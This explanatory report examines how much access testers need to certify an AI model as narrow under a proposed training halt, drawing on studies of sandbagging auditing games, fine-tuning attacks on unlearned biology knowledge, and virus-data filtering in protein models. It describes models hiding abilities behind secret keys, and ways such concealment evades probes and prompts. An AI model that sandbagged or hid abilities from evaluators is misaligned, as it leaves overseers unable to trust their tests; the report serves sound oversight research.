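# How much access testers need to certify an AI model as narrow

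## What a certificate of narrowness claims and the kinds of access a tester can have

A halt on frontier AI training is a proposed national or international rule that would forbid developers to train new AI models using more than a fixed amount of computation. The limit is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed agreements, lists four that name a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a limit applies to a large model that predicts the shapes of proteins as well as to a large chatbot, so some drafts allow exceptions. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP but exempt "safe, application-specific AI activities" such as self-driving cars.

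This kind of exemption is for narrow models, which work only within one bounded domain and can't easily be adapted to work far outside it. To qualify, each model needs a certificate of narrowness, which is an examiner's finding that it meets this definition. The certificate's reliability depends heavily on what access the examiner had to the model.

### What the tester vouches for

A certificate of narrowness claims that a model lacks abilities, which is much harder to prove than that it has them. One transcript is enough to prove that a model can write computer code. The tester who signs the certificate vouches for three things: that the model has no useful ability outside its declared domain today, that nobody can easily give it one, and that the tested model is the one that the declared training run produced and that will go into use.

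Suppose a company declares that its model works only on proteins. It might have trained the model on a large amount of English text as well as on proteins, then added a filter that accepts only sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The model would still have its general ability during the test, but the filter would hide it. Or the company might have suppressed that ability, so that the model fails every question in English until a few hours of further training restore it. Or it might give the tester a real protein model and run a different one after the test. A tester who can only ask questions through the ordinary interface would not detect any of these tricks.

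### The Safety Report's definition

The closest thing to an international definition of a general-purpose model, the opposite of a narrow one, comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It was the first edition of a scientific assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report counted a model as general-purpose if it "can perform, or can be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks". Such a model still counted after someone had adapted it to a narrower set of tasks.

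The wording has since changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define general-purpose AI as AI that handles many kinds of work "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". The main definition no longer mentions adaptation, which now appears in a note beneath a list of examples. There Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures, and Evo 2, a model of genomes, as general-purpose because such models "can be adapted for a variety of tasks". They point out that a model that learned to predict protein structure can also predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a May meeting of more than 100 participants, still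 uses the older wording, "can be adapted to perform", and classes self-driving cars as narrow.

Copying the note about AlphaFold 3 into a treaty would defeat the purpose of the exemption, since a protein model is the textbook case of what it should spare. A workable exemption therefore has to name a domain for each model and ignore breadth inside it. Testing for abilities outside that domain can be difficult. A protein model may accept only amino-acid letters, so a tester with only the normal interface cannot ask it about contract law. The resulting score of zero would reflect the interface and be little evidence about the model. To learn whether the model has abilities the interface doesn't expose, the tester needs access to its training data or its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what a model does).

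The wording about adaptation also calls for more access than querying. Querying a model shows what it does now, but finding out whether someone can adapt it takes fine-tuning, meaning further training of the finished model on a comparatively small dataset. Under the 2025 rule that a general model stays general after specialisation, testers also need to know what the model was made from. A protein assistant that a company made by retraining a chatbot would not count as narrow, and the surest evidence that it began as a chatbot is the record of how the company made it. Development records also matter under Bengio and colleagues' glossary, which describes narrow AI as AI "designed to perform only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", because design depends on what the developer chose to do.

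### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for access to AI systems from software testing.

With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs, usually through an API (a remote software interface). For a protein model, the tester submits an amino acid sequence and gets back a predicted structure.

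Grey-box access adds limited extras, such as output probabilities, perhaps some internal activations (the intermediate values a model computes), or fine-tuning that the developer runs for the tester. The tester could blank out one amino acid in a sequence and see the probability the model assigns to each of the twenty candidates. Or the tester could give the developer a file of viral proteins to fine-tune the model on, then query the result.

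White-box access is full use of the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if each number in the model changed slightly. It includes fine-tuning toward any objective the tester chooses. For example, the tester of a protein model can replace the output layer and train the whole model to continue English sentences. The input layer is also informative, because amino acids need a few dozen symbols at most, while a chatbot's vocabulary runs to tens of thousands. The weights can stay on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which the tester can run any analysis but cannot copy the model.

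Training records are the data and code used to train a model, and the logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that training produced. With them, a tester can search the protein model's training set for English prose or computer code, and compare the amount of computation recorded in the logs with the amount the developer declared. Casper and colleagues use a somewhat wider category, "outside-the-box" access, which also includes deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

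### The case against relying on questions

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had only queried them and read limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this was not enough. Most later work on the subject grew out of their argument, and several parts of it also apply to narrowness.

A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. Without extra assumptions, testing a finite number of inputs guarantees nothing about the rest. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's behaviour on only those questions.

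Casper and colleagues also cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of new examples brought back dormant harmful abilities that developers had tried to train out of chatbots. This is probably the paper's most damaging finding for a certificate of narrowness, because the retrained chatbots' failures were real but gave almost no evidence of what the models would do after an afternoon of further work.

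Casper and colleagues also argue that looking inside a model can supply evidence of absence, which queries cannot. Their example is a chatbot suspected of pandering to its users' politics. If a classifier with full access to the model's internal representations cannot tell whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, and that is stronger evidence than many even-handed replies. A tester could do something similar with a supposed protein model by bypassing its input filter, feeding it text, and checking whether the activations distinguish sentences from scrambled words. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has scaled thorough analysis to large models, so this argument depends more on future progress than the one about fine-tuning does.

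Their paper is a review, and most of the work it draws on concerns harmful or faulty behaviour in language and image models. It describes no attempt to certify a model as narrow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a respectable case for queries. It defends black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs, because such access works on any kind of model, exposes less than deeper access does, and yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, with results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That faithfulness depends on the audited system being the one in use, which is part of what a certificate has to establish. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since any tester would be expected to query the model and they differ only over what other access to add.

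### Levels of access and what they cost in secrets

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access that earlier discussions tended to combine: how deeply the tester can reach into the model, how much the developer reveals about it, and how long the tester has. It then groups typical combinations into graded access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, and matches them to the wording of a European Union code of practice.

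| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the tester learns about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, along with checkpoints and versions that lack safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Topics and sources left out, hazardous topics left in, subjects of fine-tuning | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on custom data, see output probabilities, change how the model picks its words | The same as at AL1 | At least 20 working days |
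| AL3 | Also read and alter activations, use gradients, fine-tune toward any objective | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them | More than 20 working days |

Each increase in access exposes more about the model. Charnock and colleagues regard black-box querying as compatible with strong security. Output probabilities let an evaluator infer the model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients may let an evaluator recover internal parameters and, in the worst case, weights. A full account of the training data would show a competitor how to assemble it. Charnock and colleagues think most of these risks can be contained with existing safeguards, such as APIs that keep the weights on the developer's servers, on-site visits and non-disclosure agreements. They judge AL2 to be clearly within reach for AI companies today. That judgement assumes a court can punish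 the evaluator for breaking an agreement, which may not be true of an inspector from a rival state.

The separate scales matter because more access on one does not make up for too little on another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, which is very hard to find with queries alone even if the tester has the full dataset. The same is true of time. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and Charnock and colleagues estimate that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones.

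The scheme needs two adjustments for certifying narrowness. Charnock and colleagues designed it for finding dangerous abilities before a release, and even AL3 doesn't list training code or the logs of the training run, which a tester would want in order to establish where a model came from. They also class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. This difference matters because, when the developer runs the fine-tuning, the tester picks the data but has to trust that the developer trained the model as hard as the tester asked, and a developer who wants the exemption has an incentive to train it less.

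### Why more access can only raise the score

Elicitation is the general name for getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by prompts, tools or further training. Fix a model and a declared domain. For an access level a, let M(a) be the set of elicitation methods that a permits, and let E(a) be the best score on tasks outside the domain that any of those methods achieves:

E(a) = max { score(m) : m ∈ M(a) }

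A tester with grey-box access can do everything that a tester with black-box access can do, and white-box access covers both, so M(black) ⊆ M(grey) ⊆ M(white). The maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over part of it, so E(black) ≤ E(grey) ≤ E(white). Casper and colleagues' inventory of techniques is consistent with this nesting, since it allows every query-only method at each deeper level of access to the model. Training records fall outside this ordering because data and code without the model give the tester nothing to score. Adding them to white-box access can enlarge the set of methods but never shrink it.

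Let T be the pass mark, and suppose the tester establishes that E(a) < T. This guarantees E(u) < T for a user with access u only if M(u) ⊆ M(a). So a certificate holds only against users who have no more access than the tester had.

Suppose a protein model scores 0 out of 100 on programming tasks through its interface, 4 after the developer fine-tunes it, and 55 after a tester with the weights retrains it freely. If the limit for certification is 10, the black-box and grey-box testers both produce a false negative by certifying a general model as narrow. The owner of an exempt model has the weights, data and code, and so can also reach 55. The principle is demanding because the user of most concern under a halt is the one with the most access.

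The formula needs a compute budget, because with unlimited further training a white-box tester could overwrite the weights entirely and turn any network into a chatbot, so every model would fail. The word "cheaply" in the definition of a narrow model refers to this limit. E(a) should be the best score achievable within a fixed amount of computation, and a sensible control is to train a blank network of the same design with the same amount. If the protein model scores no higher than the blank one, its earlier training contributed nothing to the result. The natural choice of budget is the amount of computation the owner could lawfully use. *How to Catch a GPU* records a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training in one proposal, whose other limits match those of Scher and colleagues.

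Testers don't measure E(a) itself either. A team tries some of the permitted methods for a limited number of days, and the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on a test, whether through the developer's doing or its own. The team's result is at most E(a), which is at most what the owner can reach. Testing therefore gives only a lower bound, so a single high score refutes narrowness, but a low score doesn't establish it. Evidence for an upper bound has to come from elsewhere, and training records are the obvious candidate. If a model has seen only protein sequences, there is little reason to expect it to know contract law, though this inference isn't certain. Training records also make the tests themselves stronger because they can give testers good fine-tuning settings, which the developer already has and which, as Casper and colleagues note, can take weeks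 or months to find.

A certificate applies to one particular set of weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version differs from the released one. A tester with access to the weights can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and later compare it with that of the file in use. A tester with only query access can compare the model's answers, but these may not reveal a change. The fingerprint doesn't show which data produced the weights, so the tester still needs the training records to establish that.

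### Watching the user instead

The principle compares the tester's access with the user's, so a treaty could also satisfy it by limiting the user's access. If the owner of an exempt model could only ever query it, a tester with black-box access would have as much access as the owner.

Scher and colleagues' draft already includes much of what is needed. It would keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) inside monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a 2026 op-ed in Mint by three Berkeley professors, describes a stricter arrangement. It leaves the decision on a pause to policymakers but argues that one is feasible if factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that only run them, including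 some with the weights of an approved model built into the circuits. An owner could not retrain a protein model built into a chip this way, or quietly swap it for another, so the hardware would cover both adaptation and identity.

Adapting a model takes far less computation than training one at the frontier. Sixteen H100s running at about 40 per cent of their rated speed can perform 10²³ FLOP in roughly six months, so an owner could use the whole post-training allowance on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The Berkeley professors accept that someone who trains a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. Today's training-capable chips would also remain in use until the new ones replaced them. Monitoring can justify a lighter test where the weights stay in a monitored building and the monitoring works. If copies exist elsewhere, the tester must again match an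 owner who can do anything to the model.

Monitoring users can't help with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and there is no list of users to watch. These are also the only models for which a tester gets white-box access without asking, so the tester has to negotiate only for the training records.

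## A blind test of auditors on models that hide what they can do

A tester who certifies a model as narrow relies on its low scores outside the declared domain, but a model that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) gets low scores whatever its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a team of auditors could tell models that were hiding an ability from models that lacked it, first without permission to train the models and then with it. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), FAR.AI (a non-profit research group) and Anthropic. They studied chatbots rather than supposedly narrow models, but a tester certifying a narrow model has to make the same distinction.

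### The rules of the game

A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or hide ability, on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag. The auditors, also three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how many models were doing so. A referee enforced the rules and rated the evidence.

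Each concealing model had a secret key, a feature of the input that restored its full performance. The red team could use the key to prove that the model had the hidden ability, and the rules required the key to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. An honest model could score at most five points below the model it came from. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to confuse the auditors.

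The two concealing models, called Cedar and Oak, came from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Cedar underperformed broadly, Oak only on a set of computer-security puzzles. Of the three honest models, Baobab and Maple came from models by the French company Mistral, and Yew was a copy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. For comparison, the auditors had an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which they knew to be honest.

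The auditors had the weights of all five models throughout. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the models or use gradients. This was a generous form of grey-box access. For another 80 person-hours, they could also fine-tune the models, using up to 16 correct demonstrations for each test. They got no feedback on their results between the two phases.

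To win, the auditors had to give each concealing model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50 per cent. They also had to support every accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

### Verdicts with and without training access

| Model | What it was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, no training access | Same, with training access | Correct verdict? |
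|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealed ability broadly | 25% | 96% | No, then yes |
| Oak | Concealed one skill | 93% | 49% | Yes, then no |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% | No both times |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% | No, then yes |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% | No both times |

Without training access, the auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models of hiding abilities and cleared Cedar, which had broad hidden abilities, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A certification office that relied on these judgments would have exempted Cedar and rejected three honest developers.

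With training access, the auditors judged two of the five models correctly, still fewer than the two and a half that coin tosses would average. They corrected their verdicts on Cedar and Maple but got Oak wrong, the only model they had judged correctly before, because they became less suspicious of it after fine-tuning it on the wrong tests.

Lack of time explains part of this. In the second phase, the auditors had to judge 21 combinations of model and test, with less than four person-hours for each. They fine-tuned no model on the security puzzles, and they didn't train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues ran the missing experiments after the game and concluded that, with those results, the auditors would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. This is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' view that deeper access can't make up for too little time, though the people running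 the later experiments already knew which models were concealing something.

### Why answers, prompts and probes misled the auditors

Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in them. The honest models looked more suspicious. An automated transcript reader reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, partly because its score of 49.9 per cent on a science test seemed too close to half. The auditors also distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, even though Yew was just the model they were using as their honest standard, with added layers that did nothing. They had expected the five models to be more capable than that standard, and became suspicious when one was not.

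Prompting did no better. The auditors tried worked examples and 16 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question), including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. Yew and the reference model gained more from these prompts than Cedar did. The only useful result was Oak's eight-point gain on the security puzzles. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors could not use the reference model to judge how much an honest model might gain.

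The most informative method in the first phase was probing, which uses a simple classifier to read a model's activations. The auditors trained their probes on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character, then applied them to the models' test answers. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But a harmless habit of using double negatives also raised the readings for Baobab and Oak. Maple looked suspicious too, until Taylor and colleagues later compared it with a larger sample of ordinary conversations. The auditors were unsure which readings to believe, so they gave the probes little weight.

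Oak is the more worrying case for a certificate. The probes gave no higher readings when Oak was concealing its skill than when the key had unlocked it, so they could not show whether Oak was hiding anything. Casper and colleagues hoped that looking inside a model could supply evidence that an ability is absent. Better tools may still make that possible, but here the probes missed a hidden skill even though the red team had not been allowed to train its models against them.

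### Fine-tuning on one correct example

In the second phase, the auditors relied mainly on training the suspect model on a single transcript per test. In each transcript, a stronger model from Anthropic's Claude Opus line solved a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. The auditors trained the suspect model on the transcript many times and kept the version that scored best on the test.

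This restored full performance in both concealing models on the tests where they were hiding ability, although the result for Oak came only after the game. Cedar always scored higher afterwards than it did with its key. Oak gained 35 points on the security puzzles, while its key added only 13, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the reference model gained as much on a group of reasoning problems. Most models rose to nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the game it had been shown.

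Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A tester certifying a model as narrow needs only to remove it, so the prospects for certification are better than the auditors' score suggests. If training on one example lifts a supposed protein model over the pass mark for programming, the tester should refuse the certificate, whether the training uncovered an old skill or taught a new one. Baobab's 10 points confused auditors who were trying to detect deceit, but a tester would count them as part of Baobab's score. The noughts and crosses result would still mislead, so the tester has to score the model on problems that the demonstration doesn't answer.

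The experiment also has limits, which Taylor and colleagues discuss at length. The red team trained the concealment in directly, and models built this way may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals, which might perform well in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. This matters less for an exemption, where the most obvious concern is a developer who builds in the concealment on purpose, but the other limits apply in full. Both concealing models came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The study covered only ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial game, and used a single team of auditors, so it can't give an error rate or any statistical guarantee.

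The trial game gives some idea of how much the results depended on the red team's effort. In that game, the concealment was simpler and the honest models had no distracting habits. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and accused no honest model. Black-box methods may therefore work against a careless developer, but a developer seeking an exemption worth a great deal of money has a strong reason to be careful.

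### A fine-tuning run for every suspected domain

The auditors also trained models on one test and looked for improvement on others, hoping that this spillover would be larger in a model that was hiding ability than in an honest one. The honest reference model also improved across tests, so spillover alone didn't prove concealment. Cedar's hidden ability came back when the auditors trained it on one transcript of a science question, which raised its score by 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak's hidden ability did not come back when they trained it on a reasoning problem. Its reasoning score rose by seven points but its score on the security puzzles did not improve, so the auditors became less suspicious of Oak. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had brought out hidden abilities in earlier research, raised no scores.

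These results apply differently to two ways of cheating. A company that disguises a whole chatbot as a protein model has to hide English, law, programming and everything else the chatbot knows. That is closer to what Cedar did, and a tester who fine-tunes the model on a handful of unrelated subjects has a fair chance of noticing. A company with a real protein model that can also write software has to hide only that one skill. Fine-tuning this model on history or chemistry would probably reveal nothing, just as reasoning problems revealed nothing about Oak. A disguised chatbot could also fall into this second group if its developer managed to hide each subject separately, though nobody in the auditing game tried that.

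The tester therefore has to fine-tune on each domain where an ability might be hidden, and because a claim of narrowness covers every domain except one, the list has no natural end. Fifty domains would take about 200 person-hours for one model at the pace of the second phase, which the auditors found too fast. Each domain also needs a test and at least one correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues doubt that testers could produce good demonstrations for open-ended work such as research. Testers would have to reward the model for good results instead, but this kind of training has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces one.

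In practice, testers would have to limit their tests to the domains that the halt is meant to control, such as programming and AI research, and the certificate should name those domains. A tester can defend the finding "no programming ability after fine-tuning on programming", but would need evidence other than testing to defend "no ability outside proteins".

### What 3,000 failed prompts prove

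A tester who can't fine-tune may try to compensate by asking more questions. The value of doing so is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on a prompt drawn at random from some collection, and suppose it fails on n independent draws. The probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability equal to 0.05:

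(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a supposed protein model fails 3,000 random programming tasks, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would solve fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of that kind. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million prompts. Spreading the 3,000 prompts evenly over 100 subjects leaves 30 for each, and the limit for any one subject rises to about 10 per cent.

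Even the stronger result does not rule out some ability. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a user who sends 1,000 such prompts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. With computer code, software can check each answer automatically, so finding that success takes very little effort.

The bigger weakness is that the limit applies only to the collection of prompts the tester sampled from. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, gives the same formula for trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect. It warns that zero events do not show that the treatment is harmless, and says reviewers should consider how thorough the detection methods were. A drug trial can at least recruit people like those who will take the drug, but a tester's random prompts will almost never contain the key that the owner of a concealing model would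 use.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. If the key is one such string, 3,000 attempts to find it would almost certainly all fail, and so would three million. The statistical statement would be correct, but the owner could still use the full ability every day.

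### Changing the weights instead of the questions

Che and colleagues tested how much more a tester learns by altering a model than by questioning it. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The chosen knowledge was biology that could be used in weapons. They saved copies at several stages and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds that changed the model's weights or activations.

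One of the best unlearning methods cut the score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70 per cent to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The most successful prompt attack raised it to 28 per cent, while the most successful attack on the model's internals raised it to 66 per cent. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the model had lost the knowledge.

Across the whole collection, the better of two fine-tuning attacks equalled or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a separate prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One method mostly withstood fine-tuning, but it also impaired the model's ability to write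 fluent text.

These results suggest that certifiers can use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate even for a model whose users will only send it prompts. If the model stays below the limit after fine-tuning, prompts alone will probably not lift it above the limit either, though fine-tuning did worse on one model in the first comparison and five in the second. All 65 models also descended from a single small chatbot that had already learned the biology, so the results provide little evidence about models that never learned the subject.

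### When fine-tuning fails

Two papers from 2026 make the one-example result in the auditing game look less dependable. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on Mistral-based models that reveal an ability only when given a key. On one of them, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reached 18 per cent accuracy on average, while putting five solved examples in the prompt reached 51 per cent. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. On a different model, which the researchers had merely instructed to underperform, five runs of full fine-tuning averaged 64 per cent on a general-knowledge test, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

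The other paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), reports that fine-tuning recovered at least 90 per cent of the gap between concealed and full performance on all eleven of its ordinary key-locked models. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent after the researchers added circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it would otherwise use the protected ability. The key still unlocked the ability, which showed that it had survived almost intact.

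Circuit-breaking doesn't always protect a model this well. Che and colleagues' 66 per cent came from a model that used a version of the technique, and fine-tuning also reached 58 per cent on one of Niyigaba and colleagues' circuit-broken models. The difference may come from the models, the way the researchers combined the defences or the training settings, but the papers don't show which. A tester can reduce the risk by running several kinds of fine-tuning more than once, trying prompts as well, and counting the best result. White-box access permits all of these methods, but a tester who uses it for only one fine-tuning run may learn less than one who prompts the model with five good examples through an ordinary interface.

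### Methods that need an honest version of the model

Le and colleagues also propose a method that changes no weights. It compares a model's activations when it answers honestly with its activations when it underperforms. At a given layer, let h be the model's list of activations, written as a vector, and let v be a vector of length one pointing from the average underperforming state towards the average honest state. The quantity h·v measures how far the current state lies along that direction. Reference-grafting replaces this quantity with t, the value it takes when the model is honest:

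h′ = h − (h·v)v + t v

The second term removes the current value and the third inserts the honest one, leaving the rest of h unchanged. The researchers made this edit at five layers, which they chose by searching for those that brought the model's answers closest to its honest ones. Across the eleven key-locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on multiple-choice science questions. It failed on the circuit-broken model that had also resisted fine-tuning.

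The tester needs white-box access to read and overwrite the activations, and examples of the model behaving honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples were enough in the two models where Le and colleagues varied the number. But the honest examples have to come from a model that hides ability in the same way. A direction measured on a model instructed to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden ability in a model trained to underperform. When the researchers built the honest examples without the key, recovery fell to about 28 per cent.

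This makes the method awkward for an inspector. The developer holds the key and has no reason to hand it over, and an inspector who had the key could just use it. Grafting becomes useful when the inspector has seen honest behaviour in one subject and wants to check others. When the same mechanism hid both subjects, a direction measured on school science questions also unlocked knowledge of hazardous biology. That would reduce the need to test every domain separately, at least for a disguised chatbot whose developer used one mechanism throughout. The evidence so far comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. Grafting also worked on three models specialised in programming, but it recovered only 39 per cent of the gap in a general model asked to write code. Le and colleagues leave open whether it would work on sandbagging that nobody trained into the model.

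Niyigaba and colleagues instead compare a model's attention heads, the small units that move information between words, when it answers questions honestly and when it underperforms on the same questions. They group heads whose outputs vary together. In all four models they examined, heads had fewer connections within their groups when the model was underperforming. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Training a small set of adjustments on those heads worked better, reaching 52 per cent on the model where full fine-tuning had reached 18. That was about the same as the result from the five solved examples in the prompt. The researchers do not claim that the lost connections cause the underperformance.

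The tester again needs activations from the same model in an honest and an underperforming condition and, for the best results, permission to train. Niyigaba and colleagues made the comparison for their key-locked models without the key, which makes their method easier to use in an inspection than grafting.

Nearly every method in this field would benefit from a trustworthy honest version of the model being tested. The auditors of Cedar and Oak had only a smaller model for comparison, and the comparison misled them about prompts. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in work by Agarwal and Agarwal, who found a weak signal in a sandbagging model but could not tell whether it came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning, because they had no matching honest model.

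For a supposed protein model, the best comparison would be a checkpoint that the developer saved before any concealment was added. If that checkpoint can write software and the finished model can't, the tester knows which ability to look for and can ask what happened in between. Even full access to the finished weights doesn't include this checkpoint, so the tester would have to get it from the developer's training records.

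## Protein and genome models trained without virus data

Developers of protein and genome models would probably be among the first to ask for an exemption, and some of them already claim that their models lack a particular ability. The teams behind Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, left virus data out of training so that the models would be of little use for designing a dangerous virus. Claiming that a model lacks one ability is a much smaller claim than claiming that it is narrow, but a tester would check both in much the same way. For protein models, researchers have now checked this by comparing the model with a second one of the same design trained on the full data, a comparison that the auditors of Cedar and Oak lacked.

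### How these models differ from chatbots

A chatbot first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. Evo 2 also learns by predicting what comes next, but its training text is DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters, and one with 40 billion, trained on 9.3 trillion. Given the start of a sequence, Evo 2 continues it. It also assigns a probability to any sequence. That probability tends to drop when a mutation breaks something an organism needs, so biologists can use it to predict which mutations are harmful.

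ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, works with amino acids instead. During training, it learns to fill in hidden letters in protein sequences. Its normal output is a set of probabilities for each position in the protein. Neither ESM-2 nor Evo 2 takes instructions or answers questions.

Some of these models are large enough for a halt to affect them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which for Evo 2 is a single DNA letter. The larger version therefore took roughly 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Training a model like it during such a halt would require a certificate, but training one like the smaller version, which took about 10²³ FLOP, would not.

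### What the developers left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded from Evo 2's training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. When they tested whether the exclusion had worked, Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and the probabilities it gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in the laboratory. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* adds that prompts for the excluded viruses produced only random DNA.

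BioNews describes the missing data as viruses that infect humans, a much smaller group than Brixi and colleagues removed. A certificate would have to be more precise, because a tester can only check an exclusion if the developer has stated exactly what it covers.

*Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral genomes, reports that ESM3-open's developers removed viral sequences and select agents (pathogens and toxins that the US government tightly controls) from its training data. The paper also mentions that the AlphaFold 3 web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. This block removes nothing from the underlying model, but a tester with access only to the web server could not tell it from a missing ability.

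### The same model with and without viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the effect of removing virus data from training. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences and others on the same collection with viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent.

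All the models received the same amount of training, so a gap between two models of the same size should come from the missing data. Chance could also contribute, because the researchers only had the resources to train each model once.

They used three tests. The language-modelling test hides one amino acid at a time and records the probability p that the model gives to the correct one. The score for a protein with n positions is the average

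loss = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

where a lower loss is better. The mutation test has the model rank mutations by how much damage they do, then compares the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The contact test uses the model's internal attention patterns to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

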